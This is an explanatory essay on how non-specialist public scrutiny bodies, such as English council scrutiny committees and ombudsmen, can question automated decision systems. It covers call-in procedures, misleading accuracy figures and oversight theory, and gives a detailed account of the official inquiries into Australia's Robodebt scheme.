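# Can non-specialist scrutiny bodies meaningfully challenge AI deployments?

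## Lay scrutiny bodies and the systems they are asked to judge

Governments use software to decide, or help officials decide, who receives a benefit, which claims to investigate and which families a social worker should visit first. "Automated decision system" is the general term for such software, which ranges from a single line of arithmetic to a trained machine-learning model. Some of the systems behind the worst public scandals were closer to simple arithmetic than to machine learning.

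Questioning AI systems on the public's behalf mostly falls to institutions that are older than the software: parliamentary committees, council committees, ombudsmen's offices and, more recently, panels of citizens. Their members are elected, appointed by a government or chosen by lottery, and few could interpret a model's test results unaided. A lay scrutiny body, in this sense, has a formal duty to question public decisions, and its members are not chosen for technical expertise. Whether it can do anything about a flawed system depends partly on its legal powers and partly on the kind of flaw.

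### Four kinds of body

Parliamentary committees usually have the widest formal reach. The select committees of the House of Commons, cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise government departments, can send for people, papers and records, but they cannot stop a minister from acting. By convention, the government replies to their reports within two months.

An ombudsman investigates complaints of unfair or incompetent administration, so it tends to learn about an automated system from someone the system has harmed. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can compel witnesses and documents much as a court can. Councils may lawfully decline its recommendations, though they seldom do. Some ombudsmen, including Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, can also open an own-motion investigation, which does not require a particular complaint. This power matters when the people a system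 has wronged do not know that software was involved.

Citizen panels are groups of residents whom a public body recruits, often by lot, to hear evidence and give a view. They normally have no legal power to demand anything, and they see what their sponsor shows them.

Almost none of these bodies can delay a decision. English council committees have a limited power to do so, which makes them a good case to study closely.

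### English overview and scrutiny committees

According to a June 2025 government statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the vast majority of English councils are run by a leader and a small cabinet, together called the executive, who take the day-to-day decisions. Under the Local Government Act 2000, a council with an executive must also appoint at least one overview and scrutiny committee, and nobody from the executive may sit on it. The UK Parliament's *Effectiveness of local authority overview and scrutiny committees* (2017) compares this arrangement to Parliament's relationship with government.

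Seats on a council's scrutiny committee follow party strength on the council, and the Centre for Governance and Scrutiny, a charity that advises councils, finds it fairly common for the majority party to hold every committee chair. Committee members are often questioning colleagues from their own party.

On paper, the committee can demand a good deal from its own council. It can require cabinet members and officers to attend, and they have a legal duty to come and answer questions. Its members can ask for documents on executive decisions, including confidential ones, if these concern a matter they are scrutinising, and the council has ten days to supply them. If the cabinet refuses, it must give its reasons in writing. The committee can then publish a report with recommendations. The executive must respond within two months, "indicating what (if any) action" it proposes to take, so it can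 choose to take none. The Local Government Association's *Scrutiny in government*, a workbook for councillors, describes the committee's principal power as the power to influence.

The committee has even less power over outsiders, since it may invite a private company to a meeting but cannot make it attend. *Overview and scrutiny*, the statutory guidance for these committees (Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, 2024), gives the invented example of a bus company whose regional PR manager fears a "bunfight" and agrees to attend only after weeks of negotiation. The same difficulty would be common with AI suppliers, because councils are more likely to buy their AI and data systems than to build them (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Procurement of AI and data-driven systems in local government*). The department suggests that councils consider writing into their contracts a duty to give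 scrutiny committees information, which works if someone thinks of it before the contract is signed.

### Call-in

The committee can delay a decision through call-in, which lets it review what the executive has decided but not yet carried out. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny's *The use of call-in* sets out the usual sequence. The council gives 28 days' notice of a decision, and the scrutiny chair is told within two working days of the cabinet making it. Councillors then have five clear days to object, during which the decision is not carried out. If enough of them sign a request, the monitoring officer (the council's senior officer for legality and conduct) checks that it meets the local rules, and the committee meets to hear evidence. It can recommend that the cabinet go ahead with the decision, amend it or drop it. The decision then returns to the cabinet, which does not have to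 follow the recommendation.

The one real exception is when a decision falls outside the budget or policy framework set by the full council, in which case the full council usually has to settle the matter. The Centre says these cases are extremely rare. The "vast majority" of called-in decisions go ahead unamended, and the Centre describes call-in as "a tool for delay and debate rather than for actual change". Its guide gives the example of Coventry councillors who called in a decision to fell trees for a cycle route. The benefits it lists are a wider discussion and some reassurance for the objectors that the council was taking them seriously.

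Some councils make it harder than others to start a call-in. In the Royal Borough of Greenwich, two councillors can do it within four working days, according to its *Overview and Scrutiny Committee* page. Other councils require several committee members, two councillors from different parties and the chair.

Call-in does not suit software very well. Many councils allow it only for "key decisions", which they often define by cost, with thresholds from £100,000 to £500,000. A council could buy a modest scoring tool for less than that, or receive it as one module of a larger contract that attracted no attention. Later changes to the tool's settings may never come to cabinet. Call-in is also no longer available once the system is running, although its flaws often come to light only when it handles real cases. The committee can still review the system and make recommendations, but it cannot require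 a pause.

Executives dislike call-in because it takes time and can embarrass them. The Centre thinks most of its effect comes from this dislike, because a cabinet that fears a call-in may consult the committee early. Early consultation can also happen without any threat. Open Council Network's *Modern Data and AI Council* (2025) records that in September 2025 a Somerset scrutiny committee reviewed a draft report and business case for the council's data and AI programme a week before the executive considered them. Among other things, the committee asked for a pay review to look at the grading of the programme's key roles.

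Parliament has since legislated for stronger committees, but only for those overseeing the most powerful regional mayors. Under the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026, these committees will be able to delay decisions while they review them, and to demand documents directly from the mayor and senior figures. Ministers must make rules on when the committees have to involve independent experts, and may let them impose penalties of up to £5,000 on people who withhold information. A mayor who misses six compulsory meetings in a year without a reasonable excuse will lose office. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny's *English Devolution Bill amendments* (2026) lists six regions that qualify for now, including Greater Manchester and the West Midlands. As of July 2026, ministers had not brought these provisions into force. Once they do, a mayor who rejects a committee's recommendation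 will only have to give it written reasons.

### Fixed rules and risk scores

The systems that come before these bodies are mostly of two types, and they go wrong in different ways.

A fixed rule is a written instruction to take a certain action when a case meets a certain condition. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used a rule that calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Software can follow such a rule perfectly and still do harm, because the mistake is in the rule. If a council treats anyone who ignores two letters as having withdrawn their claim, the program will cut off people who have moved house. Testing whether the software works will not find this problem, because the software is following the rule correctly. A layperson might well find it quickly if the council shows them the rule itself and not a summary of what the system is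 for.

A risk score is a number that a system attaches to a person or a claim so that officials can choose whom to investigate. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare benefit applications for checking. The score may come from a model trained on past cases or from points that officials assigned by hand. Either way it is an estimate and will sometimes be wrong. Officials also have to pick the score above which a claim counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more wrong claims but also flags more honest claimants. Mathematics alone can't settle where to set the threshold, so elected representatives should debate it, but it often reaches them as a technical setting, if it reaches them at all.

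A trained model may have no readable rule to examine. The committee then has to judge the system by its results, and somebody has to choose which results to report.

### What "90% accurate" leaves out

A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. A model catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
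| Wrong claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly. Here it classifies 160 + 8,820 = 8,980 out of 10,000 correctly, or about 90%, so an officer can truthfully tell a committee that the system is "90% accurate".

Of the 1,140 people the model has flagged, only 160 have a wrong claim, which is 14%, or about one in seven. The other 980 are false positives, people the system has wrongly flagged. A councillor who has heard "90% accurate" will naturally assume that nine out of ten flagged people have done something wrong.

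This happens because wrong claims are rare. Ten per cent of a very large group of correct claimants is far more people than 80% of a very small group of incorrect ones. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were wrong, and the model still flagged 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. It would flag 1,600 wrong claims and 800 correct ones, so two in three flags would be right. The flags would be far more trustworthy, but the headline accuracy figure would fall to 88%.

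The headline accuracy figure is also odd because a useless program can score highly. In the original example, a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate, since 9,800 of the 10,000 claims are fine, but it would miss all of the other 200.

Accuracy also doesn't show who the 980 false positives are. Suppose a fifth of the correct claimants, 1,960 people, belong to a minority, and the model wrongly flags 30% of them and 5% of everyone else. That makes 588 false positives in the minority and 392 in the rest, which is again 980. The table and the 90% accuracy stay the same, but correct claimants in the minority are six times as likely as the others to face an undeserved investigation.

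How much this matters depends on what happens after a case is flagged. If an official rereads the form, the 980 false positives waste staff time, but if payments stop, 980 households lose money they were entitled to.

### When a challenge counts

A lay scrutiny body can hold a hearing, write a report and receive a polite reply without having had any effect on the system it was looking at. For its challenge to be meaningful, four things have to happen:

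1. The body learns that the system exists.
2. It obtains the material that shows the flaw.
3. It asks the question that exposes the flaw.
4. A changed outcome follows: somebody stops, alters, delays or limits the system, and the record ties this to the scrutiny.

The first condition is that the scrutiny body knows the tool exists, which is easy to overlook because the legal powers all assume it. A councillor's right to documents covers matters the committee is already scrutinising, so it doesn't help with a tool that nobody has mentioned.

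The second can fail even when everyone is honest. In the benefits example, the office knows that 14% of its flags are right only if it recorded how each investigation ended. It knows about the 40 wrong claims the model missed only if staff also checked a sample of the claims the model had passed. If they did neither, the office has no table of these errors to hand over. The supplier may have one, but the committee has little power to demand papers from suppliers.

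The third condition is not very demanding in this example, though it is the one people usually have in mind when they doubt that laypeople can scrutinise technology. Any councillor could ask, "Of the people it flagged, how many had actually done anything wrong?", and the answer takes one division. A member without training may not suspect that "90% accurate" needs a follow-up question. Committees can take on technical advisers to point this out, but in another of the department's invented scenarios the chair worries that members will let the adviser do their thinking for them.

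The fourth condition depends on people outside the body, since very few lay scrutiny bodies can impose their conclusions. It also requires evidence of cause, because governments drop systems for many reasons. A call-in that delays a system for two weeks and then lets it through unamended only just satisfies the definition. If a council abandons a scoring tool because the supplier doubled the price, a month after a critical committee report, that does not satisfy the definition unless the minutes or the decision notice link the decision to the report.

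## Theories of why overseers know less than those they oversee

A committee that wants to question a risk score has to get most of its facts from the people who chose the score. Political scientists studied this problem long before governments bought machine-learning models, mostly by looking at the US Congress and its agencies. They started from an idea in economics called the principal-agent problem.

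### Principals and agents

A principal gives a task to an agent but cannot watch everything the agent does. *The Bureaucracy*, an MIT lecture (Magazinnik, 2020), gives the examples of a manager and an employee, or Congress and the civil service. Watching takes time and money, so the agent knows things that the principal does not. This information asymmetry can cause harm both before and after the two sides make a deal. Beforehand, the people most eager to sign may be those with something to hide, as smokers are eager to get health insurance (adverse selection). Afterwards, the agent may behave worse because nobody is looking, as an insured driver may take more risks (moral hazard).

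Both ideas fit software purchasing fairly well. Before the sale, the supplier knows how its model performed in tests elsewhere, while the council relies on the brochure. After the sale, the supplier may put off the tedious work of checking whether the model still performs well, since the council is unlikely to notice. The officers who run the tool are agents of the cabinet, and the scrutiny committee is at the far end of the chain from the supplier. Information can be lost at every link, even if nobody lies.

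The textbook remedy is to use pay or promotion to give the agent a reason to do what the principal wants. A scrutiny committee can ask the questions a principal would ask, but it cannot use either incentive because it does not set the officers' salaries or choose the supplier.

Magazinnik also summarises a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in which expertise takes effort to acquire and governments cannot match private salaries. The officials who make the effort are therefore "zealots", who care about the policy and expect some freedom to shape it, while "slackers" are there for the pay. The model is crude, and plenty of civil servants are neither. But if it is even roughly right, the officer who understands a scoring tool best will often be the one who fought to get it, so a committee that asks for the best-informed witness will often hear from the tool's strongest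 advocate.

Scholars have long disagreed about how much this matters. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) described two camps. One expected expert bureaucrats to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating meant abdicating. The other thought legislative oversight was enough to prevent this. The best-known argument for the second view dates from 1984.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

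In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) responded to the complaint that Congress neglected its duty to oversee government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they write rules that help citizens and interest groups look for problems, for instance by giving them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court. Legislators then respond when somebody complains.

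In Magazinnik's account of the argument, politicians who want to be re-elected will prefer alarms because they take almost no effort and point to problems that voters already care about. Congress might therefore control agencies well even if it holds few hearings.

Lay scrutiny bodies use both fire alarms and patrols. Ombudsmen respond to alarms when they act on complaints, and patrol when they open investigations on their own initiative. A council committee patrols when it reviews a service that nobody has complained about. Committees have little time for such reviews, so they have much the same reasons as Congress to wait for an alarm.

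Oversight that relies on people raising the alarm works only if somebody notices the problem. Suppose a council stops a woman's housing benefit while it checks her claim. She can't raise the alarm about the tool that picked out her claim unless she knows it exists, and the letter probably tells her only that the council is reviewing her case. She may complain about the delay, and the ombudsman may even uphold her complaint, but everyone involved will treat it as slow paperwork. She can't see the pattern either. In the imaginary benefits office with 10,000 claims, a wrongly flagged claimant from the minority knows only about her own undeserved investigation.

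Some errors give nobody a reason to complain. If a score used to rank families for social worker visits puts one family too low, that family hears nothing.

Busuioc's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies the fire-alarm idea to public algorithms. People who cannot understand how a system reached its result cannot properly contest it, and without their complaints its operators lose feedback that would help them correct the system.

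This can happen even when the person knows about the tool. Busuioc's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A Wisconsin judge referred to a defendant's score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The defendant challenged the use of the score up to the state's supreme court and lost, although the supplier had withheld its method from both him and the court as a trade secret.

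Alarms also depend on outsiders watching closely enough to raise them. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking press follow them less closely. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about Washington, where many lobbyists have an interest in what agencies do. A local council that buys a scoring module presumably has far fewer people watching. Once an alarm is raised, somebody still has to decide to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know a good deal about the procedures that create alarms and much less about why an individual legislator chooses to step in.

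### Opacity and accountability

Even if the committee looks for problems itself instead of waiting for complaints, it may still be unable to see how the system works. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons for this.

- Secrecy: a company or agency hides the workings to protect its product, or to stop people gaming the system.
- Lack of technical literacy: reading code is a specialist skill, so publishing the code does nothing for most people.
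- The model's own complexity: a machine-learning model may combine its data in ways that do not match human reasoning, so even an engineer with full access often can't say in ordinary terms why it gave a particular result.

A law or a contract can end secrecy, and an adviser can make up for a lack of technical literacy, but neither does much about complexity. The most reliable remedy for complexity is to use a simpler model. Burrell was writing about machine learning, and fixed rules seldom have this kind of complexity, though they can be secret or hard to find inside a program.

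Busuioc thinks complexity is often a choice. COMPAS draws on 137 features, and researchers have matched its performance with models that use two or three. A committee told that a model is too complicated to explain could reasonably ask what benefit the complexity brings.

Busuioc's larger account of accountability builds on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Busuioc finds that algorithms cause difficulties at every stage of this process, from information to explanation to consequences.

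At the information stage, trade secrets and complexity add to an agent's usual information advantage over its overseer. At the explanation stage, developers sometimes offer a second program to explain the model, but its explanation is only approximate and may rely on different variables from those the model used. Most public-sector algorithms advise an official who makes the final decision, so a committee also needs to know how often officials overrule the score. People tend to defer to automated advice, and Busuioc found little robust research on how far officials do so. The consequences stage depends on the earlier two, because overseers cannot order a remedy for a fault that has not been diagnosed.

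Bovens's definition also takes for granted that the forum knows there is something to ask about, which a council committee may not.

### Six gaps

"The committee lacked information" can therefore mean at least six different things.

| What the committee lacks | A question it cannot answer | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the system exists | Does software help to choose whom we investigate? | Disclosure that does not depend on a request |
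| The design | What does the system take into account, and what happens next? | Disclosure of the rule or factors, plus expertise if it is a trained model |
| The legal basis | Which law allows this, and has any lawyer doubted it? | A duty of candour |
| The measured performance | Of the people it flagged, how many had done anything wrong? | Measurement, followed by a duty of candour |
| Material the supplier keeps confidential | What did the supplier's own tests find? | Contract terms that require disclosure, at least to an auditor |
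| The skill to interpret what it receives | Is that a good result? | Expertise |

Disclosure means publishing or handing over particular material. A duty of candour goes further by requiring officials to volunteer whatever matters, including what embarrasses them, even if nobody has asked the right question. English courts already expect this of public bodies defending a judicial review, which is a court challenge to the lawfulness of a decision.

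The easiest gap to close is overseers not knowing that a system exists, since an entry in an algorithm register would be enough. But officials have to recognise a system as an algorithm before they can register it, and they may not see a spreadsheet that awards points to claimants as one.

A committee can learn most of what it doesn't know about a system's design from a published fixed rule, but much less from a list of the factors a trained model uses. Busuioc quotes computer scientists who think it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if the user can inspect every weight.

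The legal gap is hard to close because the missing document is often a lawyer's advice, which is normally confidential. An organisation can name the statute it relies on while withholding a memo that doubts whether the statute applies. A committee that asked for "the legal basis" would then have received a true answer without learning of the doubt, and statistical training would not have helped it.

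The first step in closing the performance gap is to record how cases turned out, which outsiders can sometimes do themselves. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared COMPAS scores with what defendants went on to do and, without seeing the source code, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The company published a rebuttal based on a different standard of fairness, but the analysis had already opened the tool's performance to debate.

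Supplier confidentiality can be partial. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes transparency to the public from transparency to auditors, and argues that either can make a government accountable to its citizens. A supplier that will not publish its model might let an auditor test it in confidence. The committee would then depend on the auditor, which creates a new principal-agent problem.

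Even when all the other gaps have closed, overseers may still be unable or unwilling to question what an organisation shows them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom* that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience, meaning people who can and will question it.

### Whether technical skill is what lay bodies lack

Lack of technical skill is the obvious explanation when a lay body approves a bad system, and it is partly right. But expertise alone closes only one of the knowledge gaps between overseers and those they oversee. Busuioc doubts that even judges can assess the assumptions and data behind the risk scores they are given. Designers also build choices into a model that outsiders will not question if they do not know that anyone made a choice. A committee might have every relevant document and still not know which parts to question.

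The classic evidence for the opposite view comes from *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992). The paper draws on interviews with hill sheep farmers in the Lake District, in north-west England, about the radioactive caesium that rain deposited there after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Scientists at first expected no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, with assurances that the ban would last three weeks, and then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. The fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so plants kept absorbing it and sheep kept eating it. The mistake emerged over the next two years, as contamination stayed high and people looked for the reason.

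Meanwhile, scientists were testing whether spreading bentonite, a mineral, on the ground would bind the caesium. They fenced sheep into separate plots to compare the results. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

Studies like this one may slightly overstate the reliability of local knowledge, because researchers have less reason to write up cases where local people were wrong. According to *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge*, researchers have suggested in case after case that local people's knowledge was more sensitive to local realities than the experts' accounts, and such cases have become a favourite way to study the subject.

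In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) re-examine Wynne's case and agree that the farmers knew something the scientists didn't. But they reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms, because they see the farmers as experts without certificates. They call such people "experience-based experts" and stress that they belong to small specialist groups, not the population at large. In their view, neither being an ordinary member of the public nor being a scientist in another field gives anyone technical authority. Every citizen does have a political right to a say, which Collins and Evans keep separate from technical advice.

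This is discouraging for a scrutiny body that hopes its members' common sense can replace expertise, but much less so for one that can invite witnesses. If the system under review decides benefit claims, caseworkers, welfare advisers and claimants are in the sheep farmers' position. An adviser could tell the committee that a shop worker's pay can double in December, which might discredit a rule that assumes a steady income.

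Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the specialists' work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with them about it. A committee needs only interactional expertise to question a data scientist. But sociologists acquire it through long fieldwork, so a briefing before the meeting will not supply it, and most committees will have to rely on an adviser who has it.

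Choosing an adviser is easier than doing the adviser's job. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on Collins and Evans's 2007 book, lists credentials, track record and experience as things an outsider can check. Experience is the best of the three, though it does not guarantee competence. A councillor can ask about all of them without knowing any statistics.

Many flaws are not technical. Whether a council may demand money based on an estimate is a legal question, and whether it should investigate 980 honest people to find 160 wrong claims is a moral and political one. Busuioc emphasises gaps in expertise but also argues that balancing competing values in a model's design is a political act, and that designers who do it unnoticed are making policy. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute used definitions of fairness that no risk score can satisfy at the same time,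 except in special cases. A statistician can prove that the definitions conflict but has no special authority to say which one a court should give up.

Lack of skill explains why overseers know less much better for some systems than for others. A committee scrutinising a fixed rule needs hardly any technical help if it has the rule, the legal advice and a few people who have lived with the results. For a trained model, it needs someone who can point out where the designers made a choice and who is worse off as a result. The members are then as well qualified as anybody to judge that choice.

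### Seeing a system and having power over it

All of this assumes that a committee that found the flaw could do something about it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenge the idea that seeing inside a system amounts to governing it. They list ten limits to transparency, of which the most relevant here is that it can be disconnected from power. Exposure works by shaming people into action, so it fails against people who can tolerate being exposed. Their example is the data-broker industry, which trades in personal information and has so far proved more powerful than the calls for it to be transparent. When bad practice continues after it becomes widely known, the public may become more cynical.

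The objection applies fully to English scrutiny committees, because a cabinet can decline their recommendations. Even if a committee closed all six gaps and could describe a system very well, the cabinet could keep running it.

Some other limits concern what overseers are able to see. An organisation can hide an important page among thousands of others. Code and data describe one version of a system, which the supplier may change next month. Ananny and Crawford also think overseers should look across the whole arrangement, including the staff and institutions around the code, rather than inside the model. An inspector who examined only the model would miss, for example, whether a flag leads to a second reading of the form or to a stopped payment.

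Disclosure can still be useful. Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing inside a system can prompt further investigation. Exposure can also influence people with power over the system if they fear it, and the Centre for Governance and Scrutiny thinks call-in has most of its effect this way. A committee that cannot stop a system therefore has to consider who else will read its report, because a cabinet may ignore evidence that an ombudsman or a claimant's lawyer could use.

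## Robodebt: evidence from official inquiries

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It sent hundreds of thousands of people demands that had no proper legal basis. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand documents and question witnesses. The commission collected more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the commission's preface and overview. Few automated decision systems have such a detailed record of what scrutiny bodies asked for and what officials gave them.

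### How income averaging worked

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no pay. She reports all of this truthfully. The tax office's records show only that an employer paid her A$26,000 that year. Income averaging divides this sum by the 26 fortnights in the year, so she wrongly appears to have had A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she spent on benefits. The government would then claim back the amount by which that income would have reduced her benefits.

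Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The software compared tax records with the income that people had declared. If the two differed, the department sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, the software averaged the employer's figure across fortnights. It could also do this if they logged on and truthfully confirmed an annual total, such as A$26,000, and nobody warned them how the system would use it. Many people never saw the letter because the department had sent it to an old address. Some debts also carried a 10% penalty.

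The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, had matched tax data for years. Before Robodebt, its staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They looked at about 20,000 cases a year, asked employers for details and seldom used averaging. Under Robodebt the department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17 and stopped asking employers, so the burden of proof fell on people who might need payslips from five years earlier. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

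### What Cabinet approved in March 2015

When Human Services raised the idea in late 2014, lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also had evidence that the method was inaccurate. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

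In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a brief known as an Executive Minute, that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed that they should develop the plan and the legal changes together. By early March, Human Services officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. They wrote that legislation was unnecessary and that the way the government assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change. On 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on spending, approved the package containing the proposal. The package was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

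Most ministers on the committee could not have spotted the problem from this description. Morrison had seen the earlier warning, and the Royal Commission concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the warning had disappeared. The Commission also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

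Human Services was sending out 20,000 letters a week by late 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and March 2017. Complaints prompted the Ombudsman's office to open an own-motion investigation on 10 January 2017, an example of what McCubbins and Schwartz called fire-alarm oversight, which relies on people affected by a program to report problems. The investigation covered the scheme's compliance with the law.

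Officials from Social Services met the investigators on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice to give a new opinion. She now advised that officials could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case to support this. The Royal Commission found that colleagues had put pressure on her.

In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging, and the department sent only the new opinion. But Human Services had separately handed over the 2015 Executive Minute, which referred to changing the law, so the investigators asked again. On 1 March, Social Services sent both opinions. Its officials said, incorrectly, that Human Services had since adjusted the plan to meet their concerns.

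In April 2017, the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. Glenn (2017) wrote that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made each decision. When the department had only a person's annual pay total, any debt the software calculated correctly from averaged pay would pass this test. Glenn also concluded that the system's rules accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. He did describe averaging, however, and acknowledged that it overstated the debts of some people with irregular incomes.

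The investigation led Human Services to stop charging the penalty automatically to people who replied, improve its letters and agree to all eight of Glenn's recommendations. But the department kept averaging income, and in the three financial years from 2017–18, between 52% and 66% of debts still relied on this method.

Ministers and officials also used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme against criticism from a Senate committee, journalists and welfare groups. iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program* reports that the committee recommended halting the scheme in June 2017 and the government refused. The Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

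Something similar happened two years later, when a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. In March 2019 the head of Human Services told him that the legal position was not uncertain and asked him to leave the section out, partly because of a pending court case. He removed it on 13 March. Two weeks later government lawyers advised her department that averaging had no legal basis, but nobody told Manthorpe. Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that the department had made "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations.

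### Tribunal rulings that few people could read

People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members can set aside a government decision. On 8 March 2017, two days before the Ombudsman's staff sent out their draft report, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged annual pay could not prove an overpayment. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records. Several other members set aside debts that relied on averaging.

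These rulings might have ended the scheme. The head of Social Services had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, and Human Services should have referred significant ones to Social Services under the two departments' rules. But Human Services only recalculated the debts in those cases and kept averaging income for everyone else. Not every tribunal member agreed with Carney, but one of the department's own lawyers had reviewed his decision and found no grounds for appeal.

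Outsiders knew little of this because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Human Services didn't tell later tribunal members about the rulings or about its failure to appeal. In a 2018 case, Social Services dropped an appeal that would have made the question of legality public. The Ombudsman's office seems not to have known about the rulings.

### Reports that stayed in draft

In February 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's operational problems. By early June the firm had nearly finished a report critical of the scheme. The department paid the rest of the fee but did not take delivery of the report. The Royal Commission concluded that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had decided not to receive the report because it would damage the department's reputation and her own. There is less evidence of an explicit instruction not to deliver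 it. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission later asked PwC for records of such an instruction, the firm produced eight documents, none of which mentioned one.

The missing report would have given critics useful evidence of how badly the scheme was working, but PwC's job was to fix the process, so it may not have helped with the legal question. Legal advice that would have helped arrived in August 2018. Social Services officials had asked the law firm Clayton Utz for it after being worried by an article by Carney and a tribunal ruling that relied on it. The firm's draft advice said that the law did not allow officials to determine entitlement by averaging. Social Services paid for the advice but never had it finalised.

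### The court cases that ended averaging

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February, and within days Human Services had recalculated her debt. The department eventually reduced the debt to nothing, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. In March, government lawyers advised that she had a good case and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, about the whole scheme. The department took five months to send the request.

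On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the period. The government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November the minister announced that officials would no longer raise debts solely from averaged data. A class action by other recipients began the same day. In *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, Groves (2025) credits a class action with bringing down the scheme, but the dates suggest that the two individual cases did more to stop averaging and the class action did more to win refunds.

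The government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a joint statement by Albanese and other ministers, refers to more than 500,000 victims. The ministers did not explain this figure, but it probably includes people who received a demand but did not pay it.

AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) contrasts the Ombudsman with the courts, which have to wait for somebody to sue. The Ombudsman could act without a lawsuit, but his office was so passive that victims had to rely on the courts anyway.

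### What the Senate could not get

The Senate began a second inquiry in July 2019, just before averaging ended. Its Community Affairs References Committee wanted to know what legal advice the government had received, and when. The committee's September 2020 interim report, *Centrelink's compliance program*, examined three refusals. Two concerned legal advice, and the third concerned an Executive Minute, the type of brief in which officials had told Morrison that legislation was needed.

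The government claimed public interest immunity, arguing that releasing the legal advice would harm the public interest by prejudicing the government's position in court. The Senate voted that the minister, Stuart Robert, should explain himself. A month later he had not complied, according to the Australian Greens, an opposition party, in *Government defies Senate and fails to provide information on legal advice* (2020). In August 2021, after the class action had settled, the department was still refusing to release the advice because the government might face further cases. Government News reported that the committee had again rejected the claim and set another deadline.

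The senators understood the scheme well enough to recommend stopping it in 2017, more than two years before averaging ended, and they knew which documents mattered. But they had no effective way to make a minister hand them over. The documents became public after a new government took office in 2022 and set up an inquiry with stronger powers.

### The 2026 corruption findings

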